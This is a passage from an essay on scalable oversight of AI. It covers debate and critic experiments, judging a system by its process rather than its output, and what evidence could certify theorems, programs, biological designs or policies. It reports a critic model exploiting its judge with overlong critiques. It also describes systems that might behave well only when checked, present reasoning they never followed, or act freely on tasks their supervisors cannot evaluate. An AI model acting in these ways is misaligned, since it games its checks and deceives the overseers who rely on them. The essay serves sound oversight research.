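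Critics can also slow down optimisation against the check. In a second part of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the true answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak instead of falling. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but left less room to explain complicated errors.

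The advantage may not last as producers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues. Debate did best in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025.

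### Judging the process instead of the output

When people can't evaluate an artifact well, they often consider where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, which makes up for gaps in the checking.

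Wentworth similarly argues that authors can watch their own reasoning, so they don't have to judge a proposal only by how it looks. He doubts that an AI system would provide the same evidence, because it could present a human-sounding line of reasoning that it hadn't followed.

Carlsmith suggests that researchers can gather evidence about an AI system both by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check and how well that behaviour carries over to other tasks, and by examining its internal workings. Both would help, but a deceptive system could behave well whenever it expected a check. Leike also warns that a system may be better than its supervisors at recognising which tasks they can evaluate, and may act freely on the rest.

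Evidence about the process also goes out of date when the process changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces new agents every round, so a long study of one agent is only indirect evidence about its descendants.

### What could serve as a certificate in each domain

Producers in every domain can supply some evidence, but it settles less as the claim depends more on the world.

| Artifact | Evidence a producer could supply | What stays open |
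|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A formal proof | Whether the statement means what people intend |
| Program | A proof that it meets its specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Biological design | Laboratory data and a sample for others to test | How it affects patients |
| Long-term plan | Every action, and the task it belongs to | Whether the model behind the plan is accurate |
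| Research proposal | Results from a small pilot experiment | Whether the full project will succeed |
| Policy | Records of similar policies, or a trial | Slow effects and effects at full scale |

A formal proof is convincing because a false theorem has no valid proof. Evidence about a fact that nobody has observed carries no such guarantee. Suppose a company offers evidence that its new protein won't provoke an immune reaction in patients. That evidence can draw only on existing observations, which may fit both the possibility that patients will tolerate the protein and the possibility that they won't. If so, the company could write the same document in either case, and a checker would reach the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

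A well-tested theory can rule out many possibilities. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will carry a certain load is close to a certificate, because people have tested the laws of mechanics and the strength of steel many times. The calculation still depends on those laws holding for this bridge, which is a safe assumption for an ordinary design but less safe for a new material.

There is no comparable theory of the human immune system. Before the 2006 trial of TGN1412, TeGenero could have given regulators every measurement it had made in monkeys and human blood cells, but a harmless antibody could have produced the same results.
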